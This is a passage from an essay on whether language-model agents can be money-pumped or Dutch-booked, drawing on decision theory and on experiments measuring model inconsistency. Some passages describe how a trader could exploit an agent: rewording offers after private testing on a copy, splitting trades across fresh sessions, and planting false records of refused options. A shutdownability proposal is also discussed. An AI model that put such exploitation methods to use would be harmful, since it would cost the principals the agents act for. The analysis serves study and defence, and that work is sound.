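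### Ordering stock for a demand that never changes

In the newsvendor problem, a seller orders stock before knowing demand, and anything left over is worthless. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) had GPT-4, GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model place orders over 15 rounds. Each unit sold for 12 francs. In the main version, the researchers told the models in the prompt that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The best order was 225 when a unit cost 3 francs and 75 when it cost 9. Some sequences started with the low cost and switched to the high one, and others did the reverse.

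No stock carried over and each round's demand was a new draw from the stated range, so past demand and past costs had no bearing on what the next order would earn. Yet the models often moved their orders towards the latest demand. When the high cost came first, GPT-4o made this adjustment every time after its largest errors, compared with about 17% of the time for people in an earlier experiment.

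Some of this difference arises because people usually left their orders unchanged. Some may also be chance, because after an unusually low order, both the demand and the next order are likely to be higher. A model that picked every order at random from 1 to 300 would move towards the last demand about two thirds of the time. But the models' orders stayed closer together than random orders would, so chance is unlikely to explain a rate of 100%.

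Liu, Chen and Zhong also report that the initial cost had a lasting influence. One piece of their evidence is that GPT-4 moved towards the last demand 77.5% of the time in its first four rounds with a low cost, and 80% of the time just after the cost rose. However, a model with one fixed habit would do the same whatever came first. It is more useful to compare orders at the same cost, depending on whether that cost came first or second. Their published scores imply these averages:

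| Model and unit cost | Order when this cost came first | Order when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, cost 9 | 158 | 179 |
| GPT-4o, cost 3 | 180 | 172 |
| GPT-4, cost 9 | 172 | 179 |
| GPT-4, cost 3 | 181 | 184 |

GPT-4o ordered more at the high cost if it had previously faced the low one, and less at the low cost if it had previously faced the high one. The earlier cost had no effect on current payoffs, and letting it influence orders was expensive. At a cost of 9, an order of 158 loses about 22 francs on average and an order of 179 loses about 100, while the best order earns about 114. GPT-4 showed the same pattern only at the high cost, and less strongly.

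These models are old. Each condition had only ten demand sequences, so the smaller differences could be chance. When the prompt included the formula for the best order, GPT-4o followed it almost exactly, so the earlier cost could have little influence on its orders.

### When past spending is worth knowing about

Sandeep Baliga and Jeffrey Ely argue in *Mnemonomics* (2011) that attending to sunk costs can be a sensible substitute for memory. A person may remember how much they spent on a project but not why they thought it worthwhile. Since they would have spent a lot only on something promising, the amount is evidence of what they knew about the project at the time.

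Suppose an agent starts a project only if it is worth more than it costs to start, and possible projects have values spread evenly between 0 and 200. After starting one, the agent forgets its value and then faces an unexpected bill of 125 to continue. If the agent paid 80 to start, the project must be worth between 80 and 200, or 140 on average, so it should pay the bill. If it paid 20, the average is only 110, so it should stop. The larger sunk cost is a good reason to continue because it is evidence that the project is worth more.

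Baliga and Ely tested the idea on people. In their basic experiment, participants were less willing to complete a project when they had already spent more on it. When the experimenters made the relevant information harder to remember, the pattern reversed.

An agent that can reread its original estimate doesn't need this clue. In the pilot project, the transcript gives the price, chance and prize of the second attempt, so the 80 adds nothing to the agent's knowledge of them. But an agent's record is often incomplete. A summary may keep the payment and drop the estimate, or a new model may take over without access to the earlier reasoning. Baliga and Ely's account then fits the agent well. It applies whether or not the same model made the payment, as long as whoever made it had good information and judgement.

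This suggests a test with two forks that both record a payment, where only one includes the estimate that justified it. If the model uses the payment as evidence, the amount should affect its choice less when the estimate is included. If the amount has the same effect in both forks, the model probably isn't using the payment as evidence.

Reputation can also make past spending relevant. Doody's defence of honouring sunk costs relies on people's interest in the story others can tell about them. A company may similarly want to be known for finishing what it starts. In the pilot project, the second attempt loses 5 on average, so a better reputation would have to be worth more than 5 to justify it. That benefit lies in the future and belongs to the company, which can tell the agent about it. If it hasn't, an agent that continues is guessing what the company wants.

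The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004), argues that we can have a reason to finish a project that doesn't depend on future benefits, because what we do now can affect whether earlier sacrifices were in vain. For example, someone might finish a hospital wing partly because volunteers gave years of work to it, even if another project would now do slightly more good. If this is reasonable to care about, then past effort is part of the payoff-relevant state, because the value of finishing depends on it.

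Kelly's argument applies much more easily to the volunteers' work than to 80 dollars lost by a piece of software. A tester could give a model the same choice about whether to continue after people had made a real sacrifice, after a computer error had spent the same amount, and after nothing had been spent. If the model's reason for continuing is to redeem sacrifices, it should continue more often only in the first case. If it continued as often after the computer error as after the sacrifice, Kelly's reason could not explain its choice.

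## Can an agent that remembers its trades be money-pumped?

An agent that ignores all its past trades can pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started, even though ignoring sunk costs is usually good advice. The professor who gave a dean 60 dollars and ended up with his original contract was such an agent. An agent that remembers its trades may not be exploitable this way, because the standard money pump relies on an easily missed premise about memory.

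### The premise about earlier trades

Circular preferences can arise naturally. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who prefers less sugar when two cups taste the same. The drinker can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers the sweeter cup. If A, B and C are the cups with one, two and three lumps, the drinker prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

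A−1 means A with one less unit of money. Suppose an agent with these preferences also prefers A−1 to B. It holds A, and a trader makes it three offers.

1. The trader offers C for A. The agent prefers C, so it swaps.
2. The trader offers B for C. The agent prefers B, so it swaps.
3. The trader offers A for B and a fee of 1. The agent prefers A−1 to B, so it pays.

The agent has A again and is 1 poorer.

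Suppose a tester established these three preferences beforehand, each in a fresh context. The tester would know that the agent chooses A−1 over B when its transcript contains only those two options. But when the trader makes the last offer, the transcript also records that the agent started with A, traded it for C, and then traded C for B. The pump works only if the agent still prefers A−1 to B after that history. To infer this from the agent's choice in a fresh context, we have to assume that its preferences don't depend on earlier trades, which is separability applied to trades.

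An agent might instead refuse to pay for anything it has already held in the same conversation. It would give the same answers in fresh contexts as the agent that loses money.

| Offer | Answer in a fresh context | Answer with the earlier trades in view |
|---|---|---|
| C for A | Swap | Swap |
| B for C | Swap | Swap |
| A for B and a fee of 1 | Swap | Keep B |

This agent pays nothing, but it starts with A and ends up with B, which it likes less. With circular preferences, it always prefers something else to what it holds.

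*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures preferences without any trading history, using the scores a model gives to its possible next words in a single pass through the network. The paper warns that if a model's choices cycle, a counterparty can use a money pump to extract wealth from whoever the model is acting for. Within a single conversation, the pump also requires the premise about earlier trades. The paper also found that models' preferences change with how the options are presented, so a tester would have to use the trader's wording.

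### A new session for every offer

The trader doesn't need the premise if the agent starts a new session for each offer. Suppose a database records the agent's holding, and each transcript contains only that holding and the current offer. In the third session, the agent reads that it holds B and can trade B plus a fee of 1 for A. The tester asked the same question in a fresh context, so we should expect the same answer. The earlier trades can't affect the choice because the model never sees them. Each round takes three sessions and costs the agent 1, so 100 rounds take 300 sessions and cost it 100.

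A money pump that relies on the agent forgetting its trades works only if the agent's holdings persist while the record of the trades doesn't. If the transcript shows the agent's bank balance, its preferences must also stay the same as the balance falls. If the agent can open a list of its past orders, it again has a record of its trades.

Random choice slows this pump but doesn't stop it, because the trader can repeat a refused offer in another session. If the agent accepts each swap 80% of the time, 100 rounds take about 375 sessions and still cost 100. Even an agent without circular preferences can lose this way. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C, but mistakenly swaps A for C 5% of the time. If it accepts the other two swaps 95% of the time, a round takes about 22 sessions. A loss by itself is therefore weak evidence of circular preferences, and the speed of the loss also matters.

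The loss is real for the agent's owner, but it doesn't yet show that the preferences are irrational. Gustafsson accepts a money-pump argument only if the agent knows the whole set-up in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you needn't be a sign of irrationality. In the third session, the agent doesn't know about the first two. The trader could meet Gustafsson's condition by describing all three offers at the start of every session and stating which one the agent has reached, but the agent could then foresee the pump.

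### Agents that look ahead

An agent can avoid the standard pump by reasoning backwards from the last offer. It knows that if it held B, it would pay 1 for A, so swapping C for B would leave it with A−1. It prefers C to A−1, so it trades A for C, refuses to swap C for B, and pays nothing.

This works only if the agent predicts its own later choices. An agent that makes a new plan at every step can still lose money. At the start, it could end up with A, A−1, B or C, and for each of these it prefers one of the others. One reasonable rule for such cases excludes only A−1, because the agent prefers A to A−1 and to everything it likes less than A−1. The agent may therefore plan to end up with B and make the first two swaps. When the last offer comes, only B and A−1 are left, so it makes a new plan and pays to swap B for A−1.

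Philosophers have also designed pumps for agents that do predict their own choices. In the one from *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the trader makes up to three offers, repeating any that the agent refuses. Because refusing only postpones a swap, the agent makes all three swaps. But this argument assumes that the agent would choose rationally, and would expect itself to, even after an irrational choice. It isn't clear why the agent should still trust itself after such a choice.

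*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this assumption. The agent again starts with A, but now the trading stops as soon as the agent accepts an offer.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It pays 1 and keeps A | It gets offer 2 |
| 2 | It swaps A for B | It gets offer 3 |
| 3 | It swaps A for C | It keeps A for free |

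At offer 3 the agent would take C, since it prefers C to A. So at offer 2 it is choosing between B and C, and would take B. At offer 1 it is therefore choosing between A−1 and B, and it pays 1 to keep A, which it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

The argument requires the agent to stay rational, and to expect that it will, only at points it can reach by choosing rationally. Suppose it could reach offer 3 that way. It would take C there, so refusing B at offer 2 would be irrational, and the agent couldn't have reached offer 3 rationally. The same reasoning then rules out reaching offer 2 rationally.

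The trader can also make the loss much larger, as long as subtracting the same amount from every option doesn't change the agent's preferences. The trader adds three offers at the start, in the order A−2, B−1, C−1. The agent prefers C−1 to the A−1 it would otherwise get, B−1 to C−1, and A−2 to B−1, so it pays 2 on the first offer. Every three extra offers add 1 to the payment. With 300 possible offers it pays 100 on the first, and Gustafsson extends a similar chain until the agent pays more than a million dollars. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* answers the appeal to foresight differently, by applying dominance reasoning to a modified pump.

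The argument relies on separability at offer 3. By then the agent has refused two offers and could keep A, but it is assumed to choose as if it had no past and take C. A resolute agent instead refuses all three offers.

When the agent pays at offer 1, its transcript doesn't contain any trades, so memory can protect it only if it predicts that it will refuse offer 3 once its transcript contains two refusals. A language model that would stick to its plan but doesn't expect to will still pay.

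### Options the agent can't compare

Hardly anyone defends circular preferences for their own sake, but many people think it can be reasonable to have no preference between two very different things. Suppose A is a flat near your work and B is a flat near your family. You don't prefer either, but you aren't indifferent, because a slightly lower rent on one wouldn't be enough to make you prefer it. Philosophers call this a preferential gap and say your preferences are incomplete.

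Some AI researchers want agents to have such gaps in their preferences. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. The agent would then have no preference between being shut down early and running for longer, and so no reason to resist shutdown. The proposal would face a serious problem if these gaps made capable agents exploitable.

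The simplest money pump for an agent with gaps in its preferences has two offers. The agent holds A, and the trader offers B for A, then A−1 for B. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it might make both and end up with A−1. If it tosses a coin each time, this happens a quarter of the time. But the agent doesn't have to make both swaps, and the trader may only end up exchanging B for A.

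Gustafsson argues that a rational agent wouldn't make the first swap. If an agent makes both swaps, at least one was a mistake. By separability, the second wasn't, because there the agent only chose between two things it can't compare, so the first was. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later, so the first swap is a mistake even if the agent then keeps B.

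A cautious agent of this kind escapes the two-offer pump, but Gustafsson designed another pump that exploits its caution. The agent starts with A and, as before, accepting any offer ends the trading.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It ends up with A−1 | It gets offer 2 |
| 2 | It ends up with A−2 | It gets offer 3 |
| 3 | It ends up with B | It gets offer 4 |
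| 4 | It ends up with B−1 | It keeps A for free |

The agent can't compare A with B, and subtracting 1 or 2 from either doesn't change that. At offer 4 it might take B−1 or keep A. So at offer 3 it takes B, because going on could leave it with B−1 and can't lead to anything it prefers to B. At offer 2 it might take either A−2 or B. So at offer 1 it takes A−1, because going on could leave it with A−2 and can't lead to anything it prefers to A−1. It has paid 1 to keep A, which it could have kept for free.

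### Thornley's policy

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed that an agent can avoid being money-pumped by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. In the pump with two offers, an agent that gave up A for B will refuse A−1. In the pump with four offers, an agent that has refused A−1 won't take A−2, and one that has refused B won't take B−1. An agent that refuses offer 1 therefore ends up with A or B and has no reason to pay.

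The policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as these contain no cycles and the agent knows the offers in advance. To do so, the policy would have to forbid some option X because it is worse than an earlier option A, and leave only Y, which the agent likes even less than X. But then both X and Y are worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken A.

The policy still prevents the loss when preferences are circular. In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump, an agent that has refused A−1 can't take B, and one that has refused B can't take C. The agent therefore keeps A without paying, but at offer 3 it has to turn down C even though it prefers C to A.

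*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a similar rule for whole plans. The agent chooses among the plans it still finds acceptable, leaving out any that used to be worse than another of them. The paper proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with a result worse than another it could have planned for, whether it makes new plans as it goes, predicts its later choices or sticks to its first plan. The proofs extend to cases involving chance, but for agents that make new plans as they go, the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

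One worry about such rules is that past choices could gradually settle every comparison, until the agent acts as if its preferences were complete. The essay's reply is the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. If the agent keeps meeting options it had never considered, its past can settle some comparisons, but the essay includes a proof that there is a permanent limit on how many, so some always remain unsettled.

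Thornley's policy has a different problem when chance determines the agent's options. Suppose an agent prefers prize L to prize U and can't compare either with prize S. It has a 90% chance of being offered L or S, and a 10% chance of being offered U or S. If it always chooses by tossing a coin, it gets L 45% of the time, U 5% and S 50%. It would do better to take S every time the alternative is U, and four ninths of the time when the alternative is L. It would then get L half the time and S half the time, and never U. The policy doesn't lead the agent to this plan, because an agent choosing between U and S never turned down L. To adopt the plan, the agent has to consider both cases before it knows which one it will face.

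### Why should a lost option matter?

Gustafsson replied to Thornley on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that when the agent chooses between B and A−1, A is no longer available, so A gives the agent no reason to reject A−1. Neither remaining option is worse than the other. He added that avoiding money pumps can't justify the policy by itself, because an agent could also avoid them by completing its preferences. He also didn't see why artificial agents should be an exception.

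Gustafsson regards Thornley's policy as a form of resolute choice. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he distinguishes six forms of resolute choice and rejects all of them as answers to money-pump arguments.

| Form | How the agent keeps its plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It acts against its current preference | Its preferences already cover everything it cares about, so this is irrational |
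| Revision | It changes its preferences to fit the plan | It has given up the preferences that the pump argument criticises |
| Constraint | Having a plan makes it unable to do anything else | Planning doesn't remove the ability to change course, and a real lock would be an extra option |
| Second-order | It has a further preference for being steadfast | That preference belongs among the things it already cares about |
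| Fine-grained | It values "A, as planned" differently from "A" | Having once made a plan is no reason to carry it out |
| Conservative | It keeps to the plan unless it prefers not to | It wouldn't be irrational to depart from the plan either |

Thornley's policy belongs in the last row, where the objection is weakest. He asks what capable artificial agents will do, not what rationality requires of everyone, so he only needs an agent to be able to follow the policy without acting against its preferences. Gustafsson himself says that the conservative approach conflicts with separability only if we treat the approach as a requirement.

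The argument for caution also looks doubtful when the agent knows what it will do. Suppose the agent is certain that it will keep B after swapping A for B. Gustafsson still thinks the swap is irrational, because his argument doesn't depend on the agent's expectations. But he accepts elsewhere that an agent's expectations about its later choices can affect what is rational now. This agent expects only to exchange A for B, so it seems to have no reason for caution.

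His case against resolute choice is stronger when preferences are circular. Someone with common-ratio preferences has a favourite plan to stick to, but the coffee drinker doesn't, because whichever of the three cups they choose, they like another better. They can resolve to keep A, but the same preferences would have supported a resolution to get C.

Gustafsson agrees with defenders of resolute choice that it is reasonable to respect a coin toss that has decided who gets a prize. But he explains this by the outcome, since giving someone a prize fairly is a different outcome from giving it to them unfairly. They disagree about whether it is also reasonable to care about having kept to a plan, or about not having been money-pumped. Gustafsson, who treats lost chances as sunk costs, thinks it isn't.

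Other philosophers doubt that being exploitable proves an agent irrational. *Money Pump with Foresight* accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute, because each action should be judged separately. Arif Ahmed makes almost the opposite point about a rule against taking first steps that could lead to a bad result. He argues that people with circular preferences who follow this rule don't lose their money, even if backward reasoning shows that following it is irrational. Gustafsson replies that this is irrelevant to whether their preferences are rational. That is a fair philosophical reply, but the owner of a trading agent may care only about the money.

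The revision and constraint forms also look better to a model's owner than to a philosopher. If a model writes down a plan to refuse every offer, the plan enters its transcript and may change what it chooses later. The surrounding software can also block the trades. Gustafsson objects that both forms add options that weren't in the original problem, and that these options could be too expensive to use. But writing a sentence takes a model almost no compute, and the owner benefits from the extra option.

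### Three ways to avoid the pump

People often conflate three different ways an agent can escape a money pump. The agent may value the history itself, so that "A, after paying for what I already had" is worse than plain A. It may value only what it ends up with but follow a policy that depends on the past, as Thornley's does. Or it may refuse to trade.

Valuing the history can leave the agent worse off than the pump would. Suppose that in Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump, the agent so dislikes paying for what it could have kept that it refuses offer 1. No later offer involves a payment, so this dislike no longer affects its choices, and at offer 2 it swaps A for B, which it ordinarily ranks below A−1. This escape also has the triviality problem that comes with treating the whole transcript as the state.

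A policy that takes past choices into account doesn't change the agent's values, but it makes the agent depend on its record of those choices. If a summary leaves out the options the agent turned down, the policy can't protect it from being money-pumped. A false record can be worse than no record. If someone adds a line saying that the agent has already turned down A plus 5 units of money, Thornley's policy will make it refuse plain A, even when the only alternative is an option it can't compare with either version of A.

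An agent that refuses every trade misses the good deals as well as the bad ones. If it gets nine offers that would each gain it 2 and one pump that would lose it 1, refusing them all saves 1 and gives up 18. A milder policy is to swap only for something the agent strictly prefers. This avoids the two-offer pump that exploits gaps in its preferences, but it can also miss gains. If an agent holding A is offered B for A, and then A plus 1 unit of money for B, it refuses the first swap because it doesn't strictly prefer B to A, and so misses a gain of 1.

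| Way out | What it costs | Could a model use it within one conversation? | Could a model use it across new sessions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing the history | Worse holdings, and a weaker standard of consistency | Yes, if the trades are in its transcript | Only with a shared record |
| A policy about the past | Acting against a preference if preferences are circular; reliance on an accurate record | Yes, if the transcript lists the refused options | Only with a shared record |
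| Refusing to trade | Missed gains | Yes | Yes, if every session has the same instruction |

Software can also apply Thornley's policy for the model. A small program could keep a list of refused options and remove any later offer that ranks below one of them. The program would need access to the agent's preferences, but it would work across sessions and wouldn't depend on the model finding the relevant line in a long transcript.

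It is harder to say whether language models use any of these escapes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* can't settle this, because two of them appear only when the model has a history of trades, and refusing to trade appears only when it already holds something. Models respond to their record, but not necessarily in ways that avoid a loss. Gumaan's small models, for example, became more likely to copy a failed tool call.

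Copying of this kind could be mistaken for resoluteness. In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump, a model that has refused two offers may refuse the third only because its transcript already contains two refusals. In the standard pump, the same habit would make it accept the last swap after two acceptances and lose money. A tester should therefore run both pumps. A model that keeps A for free in Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump but pays in the standard one is probably repeating its earlier choices.

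If the model avoids paying in both, the tester can use forks to find out why. A model that refuses all trades will also refuse to swap plain A for A with 5 extra. To separate the other two explanations, the tester can edit the record to show that an automatic program made the first two swaps in the standard pump without consulting the model. The model has then turned nothing down, so Thornley's policy no longer prevents it from paying 1 to swap B for A. If it still refuses, it may be avoiding the round trip itself.

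## What would it take to exploit such an agent, and has it been done?

The professor who paid the dean for three swaps lost his own money. A language-model agent usually trades with somebody else's, so it can "lose" in two senses. It may lose by its own standard, ending up with something it ranks below what it could have had, or by the standard of its principal, the person or company it acts for.

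### Two standards of loss

Suppose a purchasing agent holds A, accepts all three swaps in the standard money pump, and ends up with A and 1 less in its account. Someone defending the agent can treat the whole transcript as the state and always find a utility function over complete histories that ranks the three swaps first. But the account still holds 1 less than it would have after three refusals, however we describe the states.

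Redescription can therefore answer the charge that the agent lost by its own standard, even if the answer is too easy, but it doesn't undo the principal's loss. An agent can also lose while its principal gains. If the agent with the pilot project values a second attempt after a failure but obeys an order to stop, it gives up that attempt and the company is 5 better off on average.

A principal may care about more than money. A company might willingly overpay a supplier to keep it in business. But the company can say what it wanted, so nobody can excuse the agent's trades by guessing afterwards that the company must have valued them.

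What the trader knows also matters. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes exploitation arguments as involving a clever bookmaker who knows no more than the agent does. This condition, like Gustafsson's requirement that the agent know the set-up in advance, matters for judging whether the agent is irrational. But the principal loses the money whether or not these conditions hold, and a trader may know a great deal about a language-model agent. A trader can't practise on a copy of a human buyer, but anyone with access to the agent's model can privately test an offer on it a thousand times, rewording the offer until the model accepts, and then send the agent only the wording that worked.

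### A symptom of the defect

When an agent loses by its own standard, the loss may be only a sign of what is wrong with it. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Lewis remarks that there aren't many sneaky bookmakers around and that you can refuse to deal with one you see coming. He thinks the fault is holding two contradictory opinions about the value of one transaction. Levy agrees that being exploitable isn't the whole of the irrationality that money pumps are meant to reveal. He calls vulnerability "indicative, not constitutive" of the defect when setting out an earlier argument of Gustafsson's.

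Gustafsson's argument involves no trader. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has to choose once from all three. Whichever they choose, they prefer one of the others, so no choice satisfies them.

Levy doesn't think this works either, because preferences between pairs don't determine what someone prefers among three options. Maurice, who goes mountaineering only to avoid seeming a coward, can happily choose Rome when all three options are open, since going to Rome seems cultured and not cowardly. Levy argues that even people with no such excuse for their circular preferences, who may be breaking a rule of rationality, can still be content with one of the three options. He concludes that neither version of the money pump shows what is wrong with circular preferences.

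A tester could repeatedly offer a language model all three options at once, each time in a fresh context. If it chose A almost every time, it would have a stable choice from the three even if its choices between pairs formed a cycle. That would support Levy's case, but it wouldn't protect the principal, because a trader can offer the options two at a time. The principal cares more about whether the agent makes losses than about whether those losses reveal a defect, which is the philosopher's main concern.

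### The trader writes part of the transcript

A trader chooses the wording of each offer, and that wording becomes part of the agent's transcript. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y after reading one wording of an offer, and Y to X after reading another. If the agent starts a new session for each offer, the trader needs only two goods:

1. The agent holds X. The trader offers Y for X and a fee of 1, in the wording that favours Y. The agent accepts.
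2. In a new session, the agent holds Y. The trader offers X for Y and a fee of 1, in the wording that favours X. The agent accepts.

The agent has X again and its principal has lost 2. This can happen without circular preferences, because the agent may rank everything in a sensible order under each wording. The principal has the same X in its warehouse after either wording, even if a defender of the agent counts "X after the first wording" and "X after the second wording" as different outcomes.

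Choosing the wording of each offer is much more profitable than waiting for random mistakes. Suppose that with neutral wording the agent accepts a swap from Y to X 90% of the time and a swap from X to Y 10% of the time. A round then takes about 11 sessions, so the trader earns about 0.18 per session. If the right wording makes the agent accept each swap 60% of the time, a round takes just over three sessions and the trader earns 0.60 per session.

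In a single conversation, both wordings stay in the transcript. The second may therefore not undo the effect of the first, and the agent can see that it has held X before. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein also distinguishes between separate prompts and a single conversation. He argues that a model that answers each question in a separate prompt will have circular preferences, because it predicts which answer is likely instead of working out which option is best. His example is a model that is unsure which of several rankings to express.

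| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

A is above B in the first and third rankings, B is above C in the first two, and C is above A in the last three. Each of these groups of rankings has a combined probability of 0.6. If the model always gives the more probable answer, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, although none of the four rankings is circular. Majority voting can produce a circle in the same way.

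Goldstein thinks larger models can't avoid this, because training to predict text will keep them uncertain. But the result depends on how the uncertainty is spread across the rankings. If the first ranking had a probability of 0.6, the model would choose A over B, B over C and A over C, which isn't circular. A model that draws its answers at random would still produce a circle occasionally. So we have to measure how often models have circular preferences rather than deduce it from how they work.

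Goldstein accepts that a capable model could read its earlier answers within one conversation and keep the later ones consistent with them. He calls this consistent agent the agent of the context, as opposed to the agent of the model, and it lasts only as long as the conversation. He also suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from AI systems that had turned against them. This defence seems fragile, because such a system could keep a file of its past trades, and until it did, thieves could use the same pump.

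### One claim at two prices

Wording can also change the probability a model gives to a claim. Dragonevskiy (2026) proves in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that a model which predicts its training text perfectly can be exploited for this reason alone.

Suppose two authors each write half of the training text. One always asserts a certain claim and the other always denies it, so each is consistent. The first uses style 1 with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and the second uses style 2 with the same probability, where ρ measures how strongly style correlates with author. If ρ is 0.2, each author uses their usual style 60% of the time.

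When the model sees a question in style 1, it has to predict which author's answer will follow. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim's supporter is writing is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6.

In style 2, the same calculation gives 0.4. If the model treats these probabilities as prices for a share that pays 1 if the claim is true, a trader can sell it a share in style 1 and buy it back in style 2.

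| Trade | Trader's result if the claim is true | Trader's result if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Sell a share at 0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Buy a share at 0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Both | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The trader makes 0.2 for certain. In general, the sure profit on one share sold and one bought is ρ.

One objection is that the model is right to take style into account, because style is evidence about the author in the training text. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but replies that it no longer applies once the model is in use. The person asking then chooses the style freely, so it carries no information about whether the claim is true. Training on text prediction never compares the model's answers to the same question in two styles, so the model can't learn this from it, even with more text or a larger model.

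Dragonevskiy requires equal prices only for wordings that the deployer (whoever puts the model to use) has declared equivalent. The deployer therefore decides a question that Broome wanted to settle by asking what it is rational to care about. That seems right for a principal, who can simply rule that style doesn't matter. A defender also can't treat "the claim in style 1" and "the claim in style 2" as different goods, since both shares pay 1 in exactly the same circumstances. But the theorem is about a model trained only to predict text. Developers train chat models further, so we can't use the theorem to work out how large the gap is in any of them.

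Dragonevskiy measured the gap in four small models by asking them about the same claims in Russian, with yes or no answers, and in English, with true or false answers. In these figures, both the share bought and the share sold count as stakes, so the profit of 0.2 in the example would be 0.1 per unit staked.

| Model | Average sure profit per unit staked | Claims with a profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
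| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.070 | 7.5% |

A profit above 0.25 means the two prices differed by more than 50 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities and people's ages. For mountain heights and river lengths, the median profit from rewording or negating a claim was between 0.43 and 0.48, out of a possible 0.5.

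These comparisons came after the main test, which Dragonevskiy had planned in advance to focus mainly on consistency within a single format. The models passed that test easily. The larger Qwen models gave nearly every answer with extreme confidence, which can make a model look consistent even when its answers are wrong.

Training can reduce the gap. When Dragonevskiy trained the smallest model with a penalty for the trader's profit, that profit averaged 0.041 across formats, compared with 0.116 for the same model trained without the penalty. The penalised model answered factual questions at least as accurately as the unpenalised one.

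### Bets against fifteen models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) looked for Dutch books against a much wider range of models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They relied on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of stated probabilities obeys the laws of probability if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

They gave each model a stock's returns over the past 60 trading days and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, such as "the return is in one of the middle two ranges". The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session, without access to the other questions or its answers to them. The researchers chose this design to mimic different users asking related questions.

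Let p_i be the probability the model gives to event i, and b_i the trader's stake on it, which is the amount the bet pays if the event happens. A negative stake is a bet against the event. The trader's largest sure profit is

max over b of [ min over outcomes of Σ b_i × (e_i − p_i) ], with Σ |b_i| ≤ 1,

where e_i is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't. The trader picks the bets that do best in the worst case. This profit is also the smallest change that would make the answers consistent, measured by the probability that has to move furthest.

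In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to either of the two. The first two add up to 0.7833, so the third is about 0.033 too high. A trader who stakes a third of a unit on the small fall, a third on the small rise, and a third against the combined event makes about 0.011 units whatever the stock does.

Across the 15 models, average profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

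GPT-OSS-120B gave exactly the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so random variation explains little of its inconsistency. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events in one question, the inconsistency almost disappeared. This fits Goldstein's view that a model may be exploitable across sessions but consistent within one. However, the model saw all the events before it gave any answers, which makes it easier to stay consistent than when a trader reveals offers one at a time.

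The researchers also added short notes to the questions they put to GPT-OSS-120B, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, that their phone battery was at 70%, or that their gut feeling was a probability of around 70%. Most of the seven notes made the answers less consistent, and the worst increased the average profit about tenfold. The gut-feeling note and one expressing optimism had the largest effects.

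To see how a number could do this, suppose a model gives 30% to an event and 70% to its opposite. If a note mentioning 70% raises the first answer to 40% and leaves the second unchanged, the two add up to 110%. A trader who sells the model a bet on each at those prices, with each bet paying half a unit if it wins, makes a sure profit of 0.05. In the experiment, every question in a set carried the same note, but a trader could use different notes in different sessions, which might increase the profit.

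All these bets were hypothetical, since the models only stated probabilities and nobody asked them to buy or sell anything. Andrews and Sarkar describe the profits as a measure of inconsistency, not as financial returns. A model that gives a probability of 0.8167 might refuse to sell a bet at that price, and a sensible bookmaker would charge more to sell a bet than it paid to buy one. A 1% fee would wipe out a profit of 0.002 per unit staked but would barely affect a profit of 0.199.

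A model can also be safe from Dutch books and still lead to terrible decisions. Andrews and Sarkar point out that it is consistent to be certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. An agent with that belief would soon lose its principal's money, even if nobody constructed a set of bets to exploit it.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing its consistency only within that role. That is fair to a model asked to argue as an optimist in one session and a pessimist in another. But if a company lets both roles trade from the same account, it will lose money when they disagree.

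### How often do preferences run in a circle?

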